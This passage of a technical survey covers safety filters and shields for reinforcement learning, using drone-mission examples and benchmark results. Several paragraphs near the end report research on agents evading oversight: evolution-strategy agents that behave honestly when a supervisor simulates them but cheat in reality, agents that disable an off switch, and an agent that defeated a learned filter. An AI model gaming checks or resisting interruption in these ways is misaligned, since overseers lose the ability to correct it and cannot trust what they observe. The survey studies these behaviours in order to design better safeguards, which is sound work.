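Jansen and colleagues relaxed this rule by comparing each action with the safest one available. For every action they compute the lowest probability of failure that any later behaviour could achieve. The shield accepts an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does. At δ = 0.5 the action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. Some action always passes, which avoids the odd behaviour of a fixed threshold in dangerous states.

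The rule is too strict when the safest action has no risk, because then only actions with no risk pass, for any δ above 0. A drone at the base can stay safe by waiting forever, so this shield would keep it on the ground too. An additive version, which accepts a fixed amount of risk above the safest action's, does not have this problem.

To compute the risks, Jansen and colleagues used a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a given model. They left out everything that affects only the score, which reduced the model of one Pac-Man maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They also calculated the danger from each ghost separately and then combined the results. The largest maze still took about six hours on one processor core, but after that, each test only required looking up a value in a table.

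The same reduction would help with drones. If the backup simply flies home, the risk for each drone depends on its place, fuel and the time, but not on which targets are still open. Seven places, nine fuel levels (0 to 8) and nine time values (0 to 8) give 567 combinations. CBBA's route depends on the open targets, so the designer would need a simpler backup for the test.

These shields are exact at each step, but they have the same problem as iCCA over an episode. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to failure with high probability. This can happen because the calculation assumes the safest behaviour after each action, while the learner may choose any other action that passes.

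### Giving each episode a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a number q to the state, which records how much risk the learner may still take. For each action the learner also chooses a new allowance q(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield enforces two rules:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q, and q(s′) ≥ the lowest achievable risk from s′.

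The first rule prevents the average risk allowance across possible next states from exceeding the learner's current allowance. The second requires each state the learner may reach to have an allowance at least as large as the risk of the safest behaviour from that state. A failed state needs an allowance of 1.

Suppose the drone that flies past the danger cell starts with a budget of 20%. The first pass has a 5% chance of failure, which uses 0.05 × 1 of the budget. If the drone survives, it has (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 15.8%, left. The budget falls to 11.4% after the second pass, 6.7% after the third and 1.8% after the fourth, so the shield blocks the fifth. Four passes carry a total risk of 18.5%, and a fifth would have raised it to 22.6%.

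Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of failure in an episode never exceeds the initial budget, both during and after training. The proof requires the true probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions and an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in each state. Ordinary value iteration approaches this risk from below and could stop too early, so they use variants that guarantee an upper bound. The learner must also solve a larger problem, in which the state includes a continuous number and each action includes a division of the remaining risk.

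*ProSh* also adds a risk budget to the state and does not need a model. However, its theory covers only deterministic environments, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the exact probabilities with sets of possible ones and requires safety in the worst case, which helps when the model may be wrong.

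### Why a shield cannot accept every safe learner

A shield that tolerates no risk can make every learner safe without interfering with any learner that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that doing both is impossible in general once the specification allows some risk.

Suppose a coin toss sends a drone to place A or B. At each place the learner can choose a safe action or one that is certain to crash the drone, and the specification allows a 50% risk of a crash. A learner that would crash the drone at only one of the places stays within the limit, but one that would do so at both is certain to crash it. When the drone is at A and the learner proposes the crash, the shield has no information about what the learner would have done at B. Accepting the crash at both places lets an unsafe learner through, while blocking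 it at either place interferes with a learner that would crash only there and so was within the limit.

The budget method seems to avoid this because the learner must divide its 50% between the two places before the coin toss, for example as 100% at A and 0% at B, and the shield then enforces that division.

Heck and colleagues instead let the shield make the choice. Their online shield initially allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the learner's proposals one by one and permits each in future if the worst-case risk of everything permitted stays within the limit. The shield therefore blocks a risky proposal the first time, even if it would have been acceptable. It updates only after an episode ends, because updating during one can let unsafe policies through.

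They compared several shields on a simulated drone delivery in a grid with obstacles and a zone where the drone might hit other drones. The next table gives the results for a learner that ignores safety, with an allowed crash risk of 20%. The speeds include the time spent running the simulation.

| Shield | Crash risk | Proposals accepted | Tests per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24% | all | – | – |
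| no risk tolerated | 0% | 21% | 2,700 | 1.7 MB |
| fixed extra risk per step | 24% | all | 2,600 | 1.9 MB |
| built online, between episodes | 16% | 54% | 700 | 432 MB |
| built beforehand from recorded episodes | 20% | 66% | 1,600 | 229 MB |

The shield with a fixed risk allowance per step accepted every proposed action and exceeded the risk limit. The two shields that control risk over the whole episode stayed within the limit and accepted two to three times as many proposals as the shield that tolerates no risk. They also used over a hundred times as much memory, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of states and actions stored. Even the slowest shield ran 700 tests per second, which is fast enough for drones that decide every few seconds. But this grid has only 1,859 states, and the shields need a complete model of it.

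### Predictive safety filters

Tables of states are of little use for machines with continuous positions and speeds. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) developed the predictive safety filter for such machines in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. The filter searches for a safe plan that begins with the learner's proposed action. If it finds one, it applies the action, and otherwise it modifies the action. It makes a new plan at every step using model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan over a limited horizon and carries out only the beginning.

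The safety test accounts for randomness by adding a margin around the predicted path, and the width of this margin depends on the state and the action. The designer does not compare a probability with ψ.

A disturbance can also take the system to a state from which no plan satisfies all the limits, so the search fails and the filter has nothing to apply. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second optimisation problem in which the plan may break the limits but is penalised for doing so. This problem always has a solution, and its solutions steer the system back to states where the original filter works. Such a recovery is useful for a machine that can briefly exceed a limit and return, like a motor that runs too hot for a few seconds, but it cannot help a drone at place 3 with 2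 units of fuel.

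## Replacing an unsafe action with the planner's action

After the test rejects a proposal, the drone still needs an action in the same control step, because even waiting burns fuel. iCCA executes the planner's action for the current state. Other filters correct the proposal in different ways, and the choice of correction affects how close the system comes to its limits.

### The override step

The first of the three control loops that Geramifard and colleagues describe uses an actor-critic learner. At every step it runs as follows:

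```
a_p ← planner's action in state s
a_l ← learner's proposal in state s
if safe(s, a_l):
    a ← a_l
else:
    lower the learner's preference for a_l
    a ← a_p
send a to the vehicles
```

The program printed in the 2013 article has the two lines after "else" in the wrong order. It replaces the proposed action with the planner's before lowering the preference, so it lowers the preference for the planner's action instead of the unsafe one. Taken literally, it would teach the learner to avoid the safe action. Geramifard and colleagues had the lines in the right order in the 2011 version.

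The 2011 version also fetches the planner's action only after a rejection. This saves some computation, but fetching the action first gives the system something to execute if the test runs out of time.

In the MIT missions, one action gives every drone its next destination, so an override replaces the whole team's moves. If drone A's move is harmless but drone B's would leave B stranded, both drones follow the planner for that step. Replacing only B's move would interfere less, but it would create a new combined action that the system would have to test before executing. That action may also be a poor one, because the planner chose B's move on the assumption that A would follow the plan too.

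### How long an override lasts

An override lasts one step. The loop keeps no record of it, and at the next step the learner proposes again.

With a correct, deterministic model this is safe, but the learner can use up all the drone's spare fuel. Suppose place 4 on the line is now a danger cell and the learner proposes to fly outward at every step. The drone leaves the base with 8 units of fuel and reaches place 3 with 5. In the next table, spare fuel is what would remain after a direct flight home.

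| Drone is at | Learner proposes | What the system executes | Spare fuel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| place 3, 5 units | move to 4 | the planner's move to 2 | 2 |
| place 2, 4 units | move to 3 | the move to 3 | 0 |
| place 3, 3 units | move to 4 | the planner's move to 2 | 0 |
| place 2, 2 units | move to 3 | the planner's move to 1 | 0 |
| place 1, 1 unit | move to 2 | the planner's move to 0 | 0 |

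The first override moves the drone away from the danger cell, so the next outward move passes the test again. The drone uses its two spare units of fuel to return to place 3, and then has none to spare until it lands.

Alternatively, the planner could keep control until it has restored a margin of, say, three spare units. On the line, the margin cannot grow in flight, because each move towards the base uses one unit and shortens the way home by one. The planner would fly the drone all the way back, and the drone would land with 2 units.

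The difference matters when the model is slightly wrong. Suppose 5% of moves fail but still burn a unit, and the model leaves this out. With one-step overrides, the drone in the table has a 13% chance of crashing after the first override. If the planner keeps control, the chance is about 0.1%.

False alarms take more moves away from the learner when overrides last longer. With five simulations and a threshold of 20%, the test rejects a proposal with a true risk of 5% in 23% of cases, so a learner that makes four such proposals in one flight has a 64% chance of at least one rejection. A one-step override replaces only the rejected move, but if the planner keeps control, the learner chooses no more moves in that flight after the first rejection.

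On the line, adding a small reserve to the test gives the same protection without longer overrides. If the test also rejects any proposal that would leave less than one spare unit, the drone in the table cannot return to place 3 and lands with 2 units. The learner can still propose an action at every step.

Filters based on predictive control often override the agent until a condition is met. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stores its last safe plan. When the filter can't find a new safe plan, it follows the stored one until the machine reaches a safe region or the filter finds a new plan that is safe.

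### Masking, projection and new proposals

Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 works on filters with hard safety guarantees and sorted them by how they correct actions. The most common method was replacement, which includes iCCA's override. Replacement needs one test and one safe action per step, and works for both discrete and continuous actions. However, the executed action can be very different from the proposed one, such as when the learner proposes to fly outward and the planner flies home.

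**Masking** offers the learner only safe actions. The system tests every action in advance, sets the probability of unsafe ones to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It then always executes the action the learner chooses. This works well when there are few actions. Two drones with four possible moves each have 16 joint actions, and testing them all with five simulations each takes up to 560 planner actions per step, compared with 35 for testing a single proposed action.

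Continuous actions cannot be tested one by one, so Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range of actions onto the safe range. If a steering command can lie between −1 and 1, and the safe range is −0.4 to 0.4, a choice of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The method also changes choices that were already safe, such as 0.2, which becomes 0.08. The method requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, so it cannot be used on many machines.

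**Projection** executes the safe action closest to the proposal:

minimise the distance between a and â, subject to â being safe,

where a is the proposal and â the executed action. If a car can safely drive at up to 3 metres per second and the learner proposes 5, projection gives 3, while a backup that brakes gives 0. No other method changes an unsafe proposal less.

The filter must solve this optimisation problem within the control step. Designers often write the safety condition with a control barrier function, which turns limits on the state into limits on the action. For some systems this makes the problem quick to solve, but finding a suitable function is difficult. Designers can instead search for a safe plan that starts with â, as predictive safety filters do. Projection suits continuous actions, but there may be no sensible distance between discrete ones. For example, it is unclear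 whether flying to target 5 is closer to flying to target 3 or to waiting.

**New proposals** can replace a rejected action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the learner can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a random safe action from outside the list. Krasowski and colleagues also describe Shao and colleagues' method for continuous actions, which samples several new actions near the rejected one and executes the closest safe one. If none is safe, a backup controller takes over.

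The executed action is either one that the learner ranked or one near its original proposal, unless the backup is needed. Each new proposal requires another test. When the test estimates risk from only a few simulations, each extra attempt also gives a dangerous action another chance to pass, so a designer should limit the number of attempts per step.

The line world shows how much the choice of correction matters. Suppose there is no danger cell and the drone is at place 3 with 4 units. The learner flies on to place 4 with a probability of 60%, waits with 30% and flies towards the base with 10%. Flying on is unsafe, while waiting is safe but uses the only spare unit. For projection, waiting counts as the closest action to flying on. The last column gives the crash risk if 5% of moves fail, the model leaves out these failures, and the planner flies the drone home after this step.

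| Correction | Drone waits | Drone flies towards the base | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner's action | 30% | 70% | 5.3% |
| random safe action | 60% | 40% | 9.1% |
| masking, or new proposals until one passes | 75% | 25% | 11.0% |
| projection | 90% | 10% | 13.0% |

Masking and repeated proposals give the same result because both preserve the ratio between the learner's safe choices. Projection changes each proposal the least, but it is the most dangerous method here because it usually uses up the last spare unit. Krasowski and colleagues observed a similar effect in their experiments. Projection moves the system to the edge of what is safe, often leaving few safe actions for the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row quickly make this worse.

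The planner's action does best in this example because the planner flies home. If the planner instead continued to a target whenever the model allowed it, it could also use up the spare fuel.

### A benchmark of the corrections

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks. In one, the learner had to keep a pendulum upright. In the other, it had to hold a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, near a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moved only in a vertical plane, and its state was six numbers giving its position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt.

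All the filters used the same safe region. Every state in this region has at least one action that keeps the system inside it under any disturbance within fixed limits. A filter therefore only had to check whether the next state would certainly be in the region, and didn't need the longer simulations used in iCCA. The researchers tested replacing unsafe actions with either a random safe action or a backup controller's action.

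They combined the filters with four learning algorithms. TD3 and SAC choose continuous actions, DQN chooses discrete ones, and PPO was run in both forms. They trained each combination ten times from different random starting points, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

After a correction, the system can store different things for the learner. Krasowski and colleagues tried four options:

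- the proposed action
- the proposed action, with a penalty subtracted from the reward
- the executed action
- both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

The next state and the reward before any penalty always came from the executed action. For masking they stored only the chosen action.

As the theory predicts, no filtered learner violated the safety limits during or after training. The next table gives the average quadrotor reward over 30 episodes after training, for learners that stored the proposed action without a penalty. The rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The percentages show how often the filter changed an action, except in the first row, where they show the rate of safety violations.

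| Correction | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | −0.86 (94%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.90 (95%) | −0.88 (96%) |
| random safe action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| backup controller's action | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) |
| projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 | – |

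Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average across the five algorithms, and they recommend against projection unless the designer already has a suitable optimisation problem. In their experience, small numerical errors often made that problem unsolvable, so projection needed a backup. The differences were less clear on the pendulum task.

However, the ranking is not very firm, because no correction was best for every algorithm, and the standard deviations for both versions of PPO are between 0.06 and 0.16, about as large as many of the differences. The main comparison also used random replacement, while iCCA's override is closer to the backup controller. The backup controller did worse than random replacement with three of the four learners in the table, though Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues in which it did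 better.

The stored data mattered at least as much as the correction. For continuous PPO with random replacement, adding a penalty reduced the share of changed actions from 23% to 10%, while storing the executed action raised it to 86%. With the backup controller, the penalty improved the reward for discrete PPO, TD3 and SAC, but slightly worsened it for continuous PPO.

Both tasks reward the learner for staying near a point well inside the safe region, so safety and performance rarely conflict. In a drone mission, however, the most valuable targets may be at the limit of the fuel range, so the benchmark is weak evidence about which correction would earn the most reward there.

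A later paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), examines whether the projection filter should be part of the environment or the policy. If it is part of the environment, the learner keeps proposing unsafe actions and sees only the results of the corrected ones. A policy that includes the filter gives unsafe actions a probability of zero. iCCA's loop is closer to the first arrangement, although it also signals each rejection to the learner by lowering a preference.

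### Recovery actions for language-model agents

Recent work applies the same idea to agents in which a large language model chooses actions, such as buying a product or steering a car. The usual safeguard for these agents blocks outputs that look harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that blocking can itself be dangerous. If an agent is driving towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer causes a crash. Their filter therefore replaces the unsafe output with a recovery action.

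The designer first defines a margin ℓ that measures the distance from failure, such as the amount by which a bank balance exceeds the user's monthly living costs. The safety value of a situation is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure:

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ).

On the line, ℓ could be the spare fuel. At place 2 with 5 units of fuel, the drone has 3 to spare. Flying towards the base keeps all 3, waiting leaves 2, and flying outward leaves 1. These are the safety values of the three actions if the drone then flies home. A negative value would mean the drone can no longer get back.

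Pandya and colleagues train a language model to estimate this value for each possible action, using reinforcement learning in simulated environments. The filter uses the estimate to test whether an action is safe, and its backup policy chooses the action with the highest value. Once trained, the filter can check different agents without access to their parameters.

They tested it on driving a car, shopping online and advising a human driver. They measured how accurately the filter recognised danger, how often the agents failed and how well they completed their tasks. In all three settings, the filter predicted danger more accurately than filters trained on labelled text or on the outcome of a single step, with no loss in task performance. Agents with recovery actions also balanced safety and performance better than agents whose unsafe outputs were only blocked.

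The filter has the same three parts as iCCA, but it does not simulate the proposal in an explicit model when the agent acts. Its knowledge of the environment is contained in the value estimate, so an error there can affect both the test and the backup, and iCCA's proof, which assumes a correct model, does not apply. The backup accounts only for safety, while CBBA also plans for the mission's targets. The agent sees a text description of the situation, which may leave out something important, whereas iCCA assumes the system observes the full state. In the driving-advice task, the filter can replace the advice but not the driver's response to it.

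*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses an explicit model but does not substitute an action. It describes each situation with true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, a probability of about 17%. The system uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

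In the household tests, the monitor intervened by either prompting the language model to reconsider or halting the agent. Re-prompting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the agent's task completion without the monitor. The strictest version with halts reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with re-prompting. In simulated driving, the system warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds for the household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

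A new prompt corresponds to asking the learner for another proposal. Halting the agent is safe only if the situation is stable without it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. If the robot is already outside, halting it leaves the stove unattended. A substitute action, such as returning to the kitchen or switching the stove off remotely, would deal with the danger.

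ProbGuard's prediction also differs from iCCA's. ProbGuard models how the agent and its surroundings usually behave together, so it estimates what will happen if the agent carries on as before. iCCA estimates what will happen if the learner acts once and the planner then takes over. ProbGuard's recorded probabilities would become outdated as a learner improved, but iCCA's model would not, because it describes only the environment.

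## What the learner is taught after an override

After an override, the drone has carried out a different action from the one the learner proposed. The reward and the next state result from the executed action. The system has to decide which action to credit with them, and simply choosing either one can go wrong.

### Where the reward goes

Suppose the drone on the line is at place 3 with 3 units of fuel. It loses one point for each unit it burns, as in the MIT missions, and 100 points if it crashes. No targets are left, later rewards count in full, and all value estimates start at zero. Flying home is worth −3. If the drone waits or flies on to place 4, it burns its 3 units and crashes, so both actions are worth −103. The safety test rejects them, and the planner moves the drone to place 2 instead.

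| | Fly home | Wait | Fly on to place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true value without the filter | −3 | −103 | −103 |
| estimate if the proposed action gets the credit | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| estimate if the executed action gets the credit | −3 | 0 | 0 |

If the system credits the proposed action, the learner concludes that flying on to place 4 is as good as going home. That is true while the filter is on, because the drone goes home whatever the learner proposes. The drone has no spare fuel at places 3, 2 and 1 on the way home, and the learner rates all three actions equally at each. Without the filter, a learner that breaks ties at random would choose correctly all three times with probability (1/3)³, or 3.7%, so the drone would crash on about 96% of such flights.

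If the system credits the executed action, the estimates are correct for every action the drone has taken. But the drone never waits or flies on in this state, so the estimates for those actions stay at their starting value of zero, above the −3 for flying home. The learner therefore proposes an unsafe action every time, and without the filter the drone would crash. If landing earned 10 points, flying home would be worth 7 and the learner would prefer it, but only because the starting value is below 7.

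With the filter on, the drone lands safely under both rules, so its rewards give no sign of the problem.

### The penalty in iCCA

In 2010, Redding and colleagues added a second signal called a "virtual reward", a large negative value that the learner receives from the safety test rather than the environment when its proposal is rejected. In their experiments, they set the preference to 100 for the planner's actions and −100 for risky ones. In 2011, Geramifard and colleagues instead subtracted a fixed amount from the rejected action's preference, and tried amounts of 1, 10 and 100. In the 2013 article, they call this amount λ and set it to 100. After applying the penalty, the learner updates its values and preferences using the executed action.

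The size of λ matters because softmax probabilities depend exponentially on preferences. If two actions have equal preferences and the temperature is 1, as in the MIT experiments, a penalty of 1 lowers the probability of the rejected action from 50% to 27%. A penalty of 10 lowers it to 0.005%. After a penalty of 100, the learner will almost never propose the action again, even if the rejection was a false alarm.

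A small penalty can also wear off. After each step, the actor adds the learning rate α times the estimated value of the executed action to that action's preference. For flying home from place 3, this value is −3, so with α = 0.01 the preference for flying home falls by 0.03 on each visit. A penalty of 1 would wear off after about 33 visits, and the learner would start proposing the unsafe action again. A penalty of 100 would last for more than 3,000 visits.

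The misprint in the 2013 listing, which subtracts λ from the preference for the planner's action, would have the opposite effect. That preference would fall from its initial value of 100 to 0 at the first override and to −100 at the second, while the preferences for the unsafe actions stayed at 0. From then on, the learner would propose almost only unsafe actions. A programmer who had copied the error could notice it because the number of overrides would rise during training.

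The second control loop, for learners such as SARSA, has no penalty. It passes only the executed action to the learner, so rejected actions keep their starting values, as in the last row of the table. A designer could start all estimates at a very low value, but then the learner would also avoid safe actions it had not tried.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe a more informative option, adapted from work by Phan and colleagues. ("Run time assurance" is another name for a safety filter.) After an override, the system stores the executed action with its real outcome and, as a second experience, the rejected action with the outcome that the filter predicts. The iCCA test already simulates the rejected flight until the tank is empty, so it could supply the value of −103 with almost no extra computation.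 The learner would then have correct estimates for all three actions without ever crashing. After a false alarm, however, it would learn about a crash that would not have happened. Hamilton and colleagues left this option for future work, and so far it only suits learners that can use data from actions they did not choose.

### Which learners adapt to overrides

Overrides also affect decisions made earlier in the flight. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether a learner avoids places where the system often overrides it depends on its update rule. They extended the Markov decision process with a function that gives the probability of executing each action, given the current state and the learner's policy. This function can represent overrides, as well as other changes to actions such as those caused by damage to a robot's motors.

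Three of the methods they compared credit the executed action, and differ only in how they value the next state s′:

- **Q-learning** uses the highest estimated value of any action in s′.
- **Virtual SARSA** uses the value of an action drawn from the learner's own policy in s′.
- **Empirical SARSA** uses the value of the action that the system actually executes in s′.

Suppose the drone is at place 2 with 6 units of fuel, and a target at place 4 is worth 20 points. The drone has exactly enough fuel to fly there and home. But a faulty test rejects the move from place 3 to place 4 nine times out of ten. When it does, the planner flies the drone home. From place 3, reaching the target and returning is worth −1 + 20 − 4 = 15, and flying straight home is worth −3.

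Q-learning values the move to place 3 at −1 + 15 = 14, as if there were no test. Empirical SARSA values it at −1 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.2, which is slightly worse than the −2 for flying home from place 2. The Q-learner therefore keeps flying out and usually has to turn back, while empirical SARSA goes home at once. If the drone reached place 3, though, empirical SARSA would still propose the move to place 4, because it accounts for later overrides but does not account for the one that its current proposal might cause.

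Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual SARSA eventually find the policy that would be best if there were no overrides, though virtual SARSA must also become greedy over time. This extends a result from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which aimed to ensure that an agent would not learn to prevent or seek interruptions by a human operator. The paper proved that Q-learning already has this property and that SARSA needs only a small change to acquire it.

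The proof by Langlois and Everitt requires the system to execute every action in every state infinitely often. An effective filter prevents this, so the theorem does not cover actions that iCCA always rejects. At place 3 with 3 units, Q-learning would leave the value of flying on at its initial zero, as SARSA does. The guarantee for empirical SARSA is even weaker, because the equations it is meant to solve sometimes have no solution.

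Evolution strategies adapt completely to overrides because they try variations of a whole policy and favour those that earn the most reward, without recording which action the system executed in each state. They may therefore learn to propose actions that get past the check.

Langlois and Everitt demonstrated this with a small decision problem. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Doing the task as intended earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in each case. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow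 from these rules.

| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual SARSA | reality | cheats | tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| empirical SARSA | simulation | cheats | tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| evolution strategies | reality | works honestly | cheats | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would earn 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA may be preferable despite earning the least, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

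This way of getting around the filter would not work against iCCA, because its test never simulates the learner's policy. A drone also gains nothing by crashing, so its incentive to get around a filter is weaker than when the filter forbids something that would increase reward, such as breaking a speed limit. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

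Two further tests showed that ignoring overrides is not always better. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA did not disable the switch but drank the whisky, while empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can make Q-learning adapt to overrides too by storing the proposed action instead of the executed one, because the override then becomes part of the environment.

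iCCA's SARSA loop stores executed actions and corresponds to empirical SARSA. Langlois and Everitt did not test an actor-critic learner, but iCCA's critic uses the same SARSA update, so its values should also reflect later overrides. The λ penalty adds the response to the current override that empirical SARSA lacks.

### Dependence on the filter

A learner depends on its filter if it becomes unsafe or fails at its task when the filter is switched off. The MIT papers cannot show whether this happened, because Geramifard and colleagues evaluated the actor-critic learner only with the filter on, replacing its unsafe moves with the planner's.

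Hamilton and colleagues tested whether agents learn to depend on the filter. They trained 880 agents, ten for each combination of task, learning algorithm, filter and type of stored data, then tested each one 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft had to arrive slowly, so the filter enforced a speed limit that became stricter near the target.

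The next table gives success rates for PPO agents with the filter most similar to iCCA's, which simulates a backup controller after each proposed action. The agents stored their proposed actions, and some also received a penalty for each override.

| Task | Penalty | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
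| docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

A penalty of only 0.001 points per override, compared with 1 point for docking, reduced dependence on the filter in 2D docking and improved success in 3D docking. Not every agent in a group became dependent. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is partly due to chance and is always a risk when training with a filter.

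Agents can also depend on the filter without this showing in their success rates. With another filter, which checked proposals against a safe region defined in advance, the unpenalised agents in 2D docking succeeded 85% of the time with the filter and 83% without it. But without it they broke the speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps per attempt, while agents trained with the penalty did so on about 1 of 703. The filter was not the only cause, because agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty broke the limit on about half of their steps, and their reward gave them no incentive to slow down.

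Storing the executed action worked badly with PPO. In 2D docking with the second filter, these agents never succeeded, and the filter intervened on nearly every step. On the pendulum they needed about 28 interventions per 200 steps, and without the filter they lasted only 65 steps on average. PPO is an on-policy method, so it is designed to learn only from actions chosen by its current policy, but the stored data also included the backup's actions. Krasowski and colleagues found the same weakness in their benchmark. SAC, an off-policy method that can learn from other policies' actions, balanced the pendulum well with this type of data. In 2D docking SAC almost never succeeded under any arrangement, so its results there reveal little about dependence on the filter.

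*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) examines how large the penalty should be, which Hamilton and colleagues did not. It uses PPO to train a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight. The path extends slightly beyond the permitted area, so the drone cannot follow it perfectly without breaking the limits. The filter uses projection, and the penalty is a weight times the squared size of the correction. Each training episode with the filter begins in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. The comparison agents train without a filter and receive a fixed penalty for each violation. The highest possible return is 250.

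| Training | Penalty or weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| without filter | 0 | 200 | 222 |
| without filter | 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| with filter | 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| with filter | 1 | 214 | 31 |
| with filter | 10 | 211 | 211 |
| with filter | 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty weight, the agents performed well with the filter and almost completely failed without it. At a weight of 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 when the filter was off. All the agents broke limits without the filter, whatever the penalty weight.

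Training with the filter helped little once the comparison agents also received a penalty. Agents trained with the filter had a best return of 214, 2% above the comparison agents' 210, with standard deviations of about 14. On a real quadrotor with the filter on, agents trained with the filter scored up to 316 out of 375, while agents trained without it but with a violation penalty of 1 scored 312. Agents trained with neither scored 264. Most of the improvement over 264 therefore seems to come from discouraging unsafe actions in some way.

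*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives a theoretical basis for penalising overrides. An advantage function compares an action with what a given policy would do. Applied to safety, it measures the risk that the action adds, r(s, a) − r(s). Filtering on this quantity and penalising every override gives safety guarantees during training and for the deployed policy. How much performance is lost depends on how often the filter would override the best policy. In the example with the faulty test, the best policy flies to place 4, but the penalty would teach the learner not to fly there.

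*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter does not lower the performance a learner eventually reaches if the filter is permissive enough. In the Goal navigation task, agents trained with two different filters earned nearly identical returns, and both did much better than a method that learns to respect constraints without a filter.

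A learner can also benefit from a filter that stays on. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learner chooses both a control command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits save communication. Disabling both the override and its penalty shortened the average wait on a simulated quadrotor from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and tripled one measure of how far the drone strayed. On a cart balancing a pole, the average wait fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds. Because the experiment disabled the override and the penalty together, it does not show how much each contributed.

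### Keeping the filter or training for its removal

A designer should decide before training whether the filter will stay on, because the two cases call for different penalties and different tests.

If the finished system will keep the filter, the learner can depend on it to some extent, and training and evaluation should both use that same filter. On-policy methods such as PPO should store the proposed action. Off-policy methods can store either the proposed or the executed action, and a tabular learner can use iCCA's update. A moderate penalty is enough to keep overrides rare. In the quadrotor experiment, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 reduced the return by about 5%.

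A filter failure is more serious when the learner depends on the filter. If the filter stops working on one flight in a thousand, and the drone crashes on 96% of those flights, as with the tied values on the line, the operator will lose a drone about every 1,040 flights. The system should detect when the filter has failed and fly the drone home without using the learner.

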